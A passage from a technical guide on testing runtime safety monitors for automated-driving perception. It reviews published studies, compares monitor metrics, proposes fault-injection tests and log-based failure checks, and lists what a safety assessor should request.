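*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the three measures to photographs of real roads. Its monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which an image can belong partly to a category such as "clear night on a city street". The monitor learned ten categories from the weather, scene, time of day and image quality of 6,127 labelled photographs in BDD100k, a public driving dataset. It linked two of these categories to missed objects. The monitor's main advantage is that engineers can read the resulting rules.

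The team compared it with three other trained classifiers and a random one on a validation set of 2,626 photographs. The monitors had to predict when an object detector would miss something. The last column is the safety gain divided by the total hazard, calculated from the published values.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 51% |
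| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 7% |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% |

Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than existing monitors do, but it had the lowest safety gain of the five. It kept the car available mainly by rejecting few photographs. The figures imply that it rejected about 84, of which 46 contained an error. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works reliably. That explanation is hard to accept because the detector still missed something in at least about 40% of the photographs.

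Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total in every row of the table, but the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. Different divisors would explain the values for the four trained monitors. Two rows appear to divide the same 1,088 errors by all 2,626 photographs, and the other two by the roughly 2,290 taken in the recommended conditions. The share of errors caught doesn't depend on the number of photographs, so it is the safer column to compare.

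In a second comparison, only a missed car in the road ahead counted as an error. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these errors. The neural network caught most of them but needlessly rejected 77% of the photographs. The published values imply only about 13 of these errors, too few to rank the monitors with confidence.

The study scored single photographs, which is the bigger limitation for testing the response policy. In its driving scenario, a crash takes 14 missed detections in a row, nine before the car's tracking software loses the vehicle ahead and five more before impact. The study also included no operator or fallback action.

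### Studies that include the response

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in their literature review, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that most studies of safety monitors stop at a simple warning flag and don't investigate the recovery action.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) tests a monitor called FuzzOD in an automated parking system. FuzzOD compares the object detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion. When an animal or other unknown object appeared, the detector usually failed to recognise it, but FuzzOD raised its risk level and sent that level to a safety function that stops the car. Stopping is an easy fallback at parking speed, so the result doesn't apply to motorway driving.

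Two of the 2026 simulations described earlier cover more of the chain, since Tsai and Hariri included a fallback and Qin and colleagues included human takeover. Neither included a real shift test, so their results can't replace a test of the designer's own policy.

### A test procedure

The basic method is to run the same episode with and without the policy and compare the outcomes. Ferreira and colleagues cite driving studies that did this in simulation to count the misbehaviours a monitor had prevented. Recorded video can test the monitor only up to its first response. Once the car slows down in response, the recording no longer matches its motion, so the tester needs a simulator or a closed track. Ferreira and colleagues also cite evidence that offline tests are too optimistic, because simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

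The table gives a minimum set of tests for the sign reader. The expected results are for the five-state policy with the later changes to its alarm deadline, takeover rule and CLEAR button.

| Test | What the tester changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Starts recorded fog at different points in the 4.5-second cycle and at different distances from a junction | The car has stopped using the sign reader while it still has room to stop |
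| Severity | Varies the true distance from 0.10 to 0.60 | A result above 0.40 raises an alarm at once |
| Lingering haze | Causes one failure, then holds the distance at 0.18 | Restricted state after 30 seconds, alarm 60 seconds later |
| Shift without errors | Replays overcast days on which the classifier works well | Few interruptions, all of them counted |
| Errors without a shift | Puts misleading stickers on signs in clear weather | The shift test passes, and another safeguard has to catch the error |
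| Blocked sensor | Covers the lens, freezes the picture or unplugs the camera | Alarm after the next full window, or at once if the camera is unplugged |
| Crashed monitor | Stops the program after a clear test | Alarm after 13.5 seconds |
| Faulty messages | Delays, repeats, reorders or forges fleet warnings | Cars ignore expired and forged warnings, and an old "distrusted" message doesn't override a newer "trusted" one |
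| Silent operator | Sends no reply, or only an acknowledgement | Fallback starts after 10 seconds |
| Late operator | Sends a reply after 11 seconds | The driver can still take over during the fallback |
| Several robots | Sends ten cars into fog, one of them with a cracked lens | One grouped alarm, ten separate timers, and the cracked lens still shows up once the others have recovered |

The frozen picture should have its own test because the images still look clear. The monitor should detect the freeze anyway, because if every image in a window has the same contrast, the window's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value, and the largest gap from a smooth reference curve is at least 0.5. If the picture freezes near the end of a window, the monitor will need one more window to detect it.

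Once the policy handles each fault alone, the tester should combine them. Fog, a lost radio link and an unresponsive operator can easily occur together in a remote valley, and the policy may still fail when two timers run out at the same moment.

Scripted replies test the timers but not how operators respond. To measure that, the tester needs real operators doing their usual work, with test alarms spread over normal shifts, because operators who are waiting for an alarm will answer it faster than those who are busy with another car.

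Even if a policy misses none of 300 independent hazardous episodes, its true miss rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. That bound wouldn't hold if all 300 episodes came from the same foggy morning, so they need to cover different days, roads and kinds of fault. The tester should also keep them separate from the data used to set the thresholds.

### Signs of failure in the logs

A log that records only alarms will miss most failures of the policy. For every test, the log should store the distance, the number of images, the state before and after, and the readings of all timers. It should also record when each message was sent, received and answered, and which inputs the fallback action used.

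| Failure | Trace in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid switching | Far more than eight moves an hour from normal to collecting on clear days | Thresholds too close to ordinary variation |
| Endless retesting | More than 30 seconds of collecting with no change of state | A timer that restarts with each new result |
| Alarm flood | Many alarms from one road or one model version within a few minutes | No grouping, or cars repeating each other's warnings |
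| Unanswered alarm | An alarm with no reply and no fallback | A timer that stops on acknowledgement |
| Reflex clearing | Replies within a second, alarm after alarm | An operator who no longer looks before pressing the button |
| Dependent fallback | Readings from the distrusted component among the fallback's inputs | A shared detector that nobody listed |

The car runs a test every 4.5 seconds, or 800 an hour, so a 1% failure rate should put it in the collecting state about eight times an hour by chance.

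Endless retesting can be hard to spot because each line of the log looks normal. This invented extract contains a timer fault:

```
time         distance   state        time in state
08:14:04.5   0.27       COLLECTING   0.0 s
08:14:09.0   0.18       COLLECTING   4.5 s
08:14:13.5   0.19       COLLECTING   4.5 s
08:14:18.0   0.17       COLLECTING   4.5 s
```

The last two entries should be 9.0 and 13.5 seconds. The software restarts the timer after each test, so the 30-second limit never takes effect. A tester who checks only that the limit exists in the code would miss this.

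The log may not show that a fallback depends on the faulty detector if the dependence runs through another component. Testers can check for this directly by running the fallback twice in simulation from the same starting point, replacing the detector's output with nonsense in the second run. If the car takes a different path, the fallback still depends on that output.

### What an assessor should ask to see

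Hodge and colleagues expect a deployed system to log any violation that would invalidate its safety case, the documented argument that it is acceptably safe. They also want a strategy that sets out the immediate action after an alert, an assessment of its impact and the steps to fix the cause. For a shift monitor and its response policy, an assessor can turn this into specific requests:

- the list of conditions in which the developers validated the perception component, and proof that the reference set covers them
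- accuracy at each distance on labelled data, including shifts that do no harm and errors that occur without a shift
- safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for the whole policy, with the raw counts, the definition of a hazard and the assumed frequency of harmful shifts
- the worst measured time from the start of a shift to a safe state, set against the time the hazard allows
- response times from real operators under a normal workload, including the alarms they never answered
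- the fallback's list of inputs, and the result of running it with the distrusted output replaced
- complete logs from the combined-fault tests
- the rule for repeating these tests after a change to the model, camera, thresholds or staffing
- the tests that the policy failed during development, and what the developers changed as a result

The last request is easy to overlook. A developer who has delayed messages, covered lenses and withheld replies will almost certainly have found failures, so a record without any suggests that the tests were too easy.
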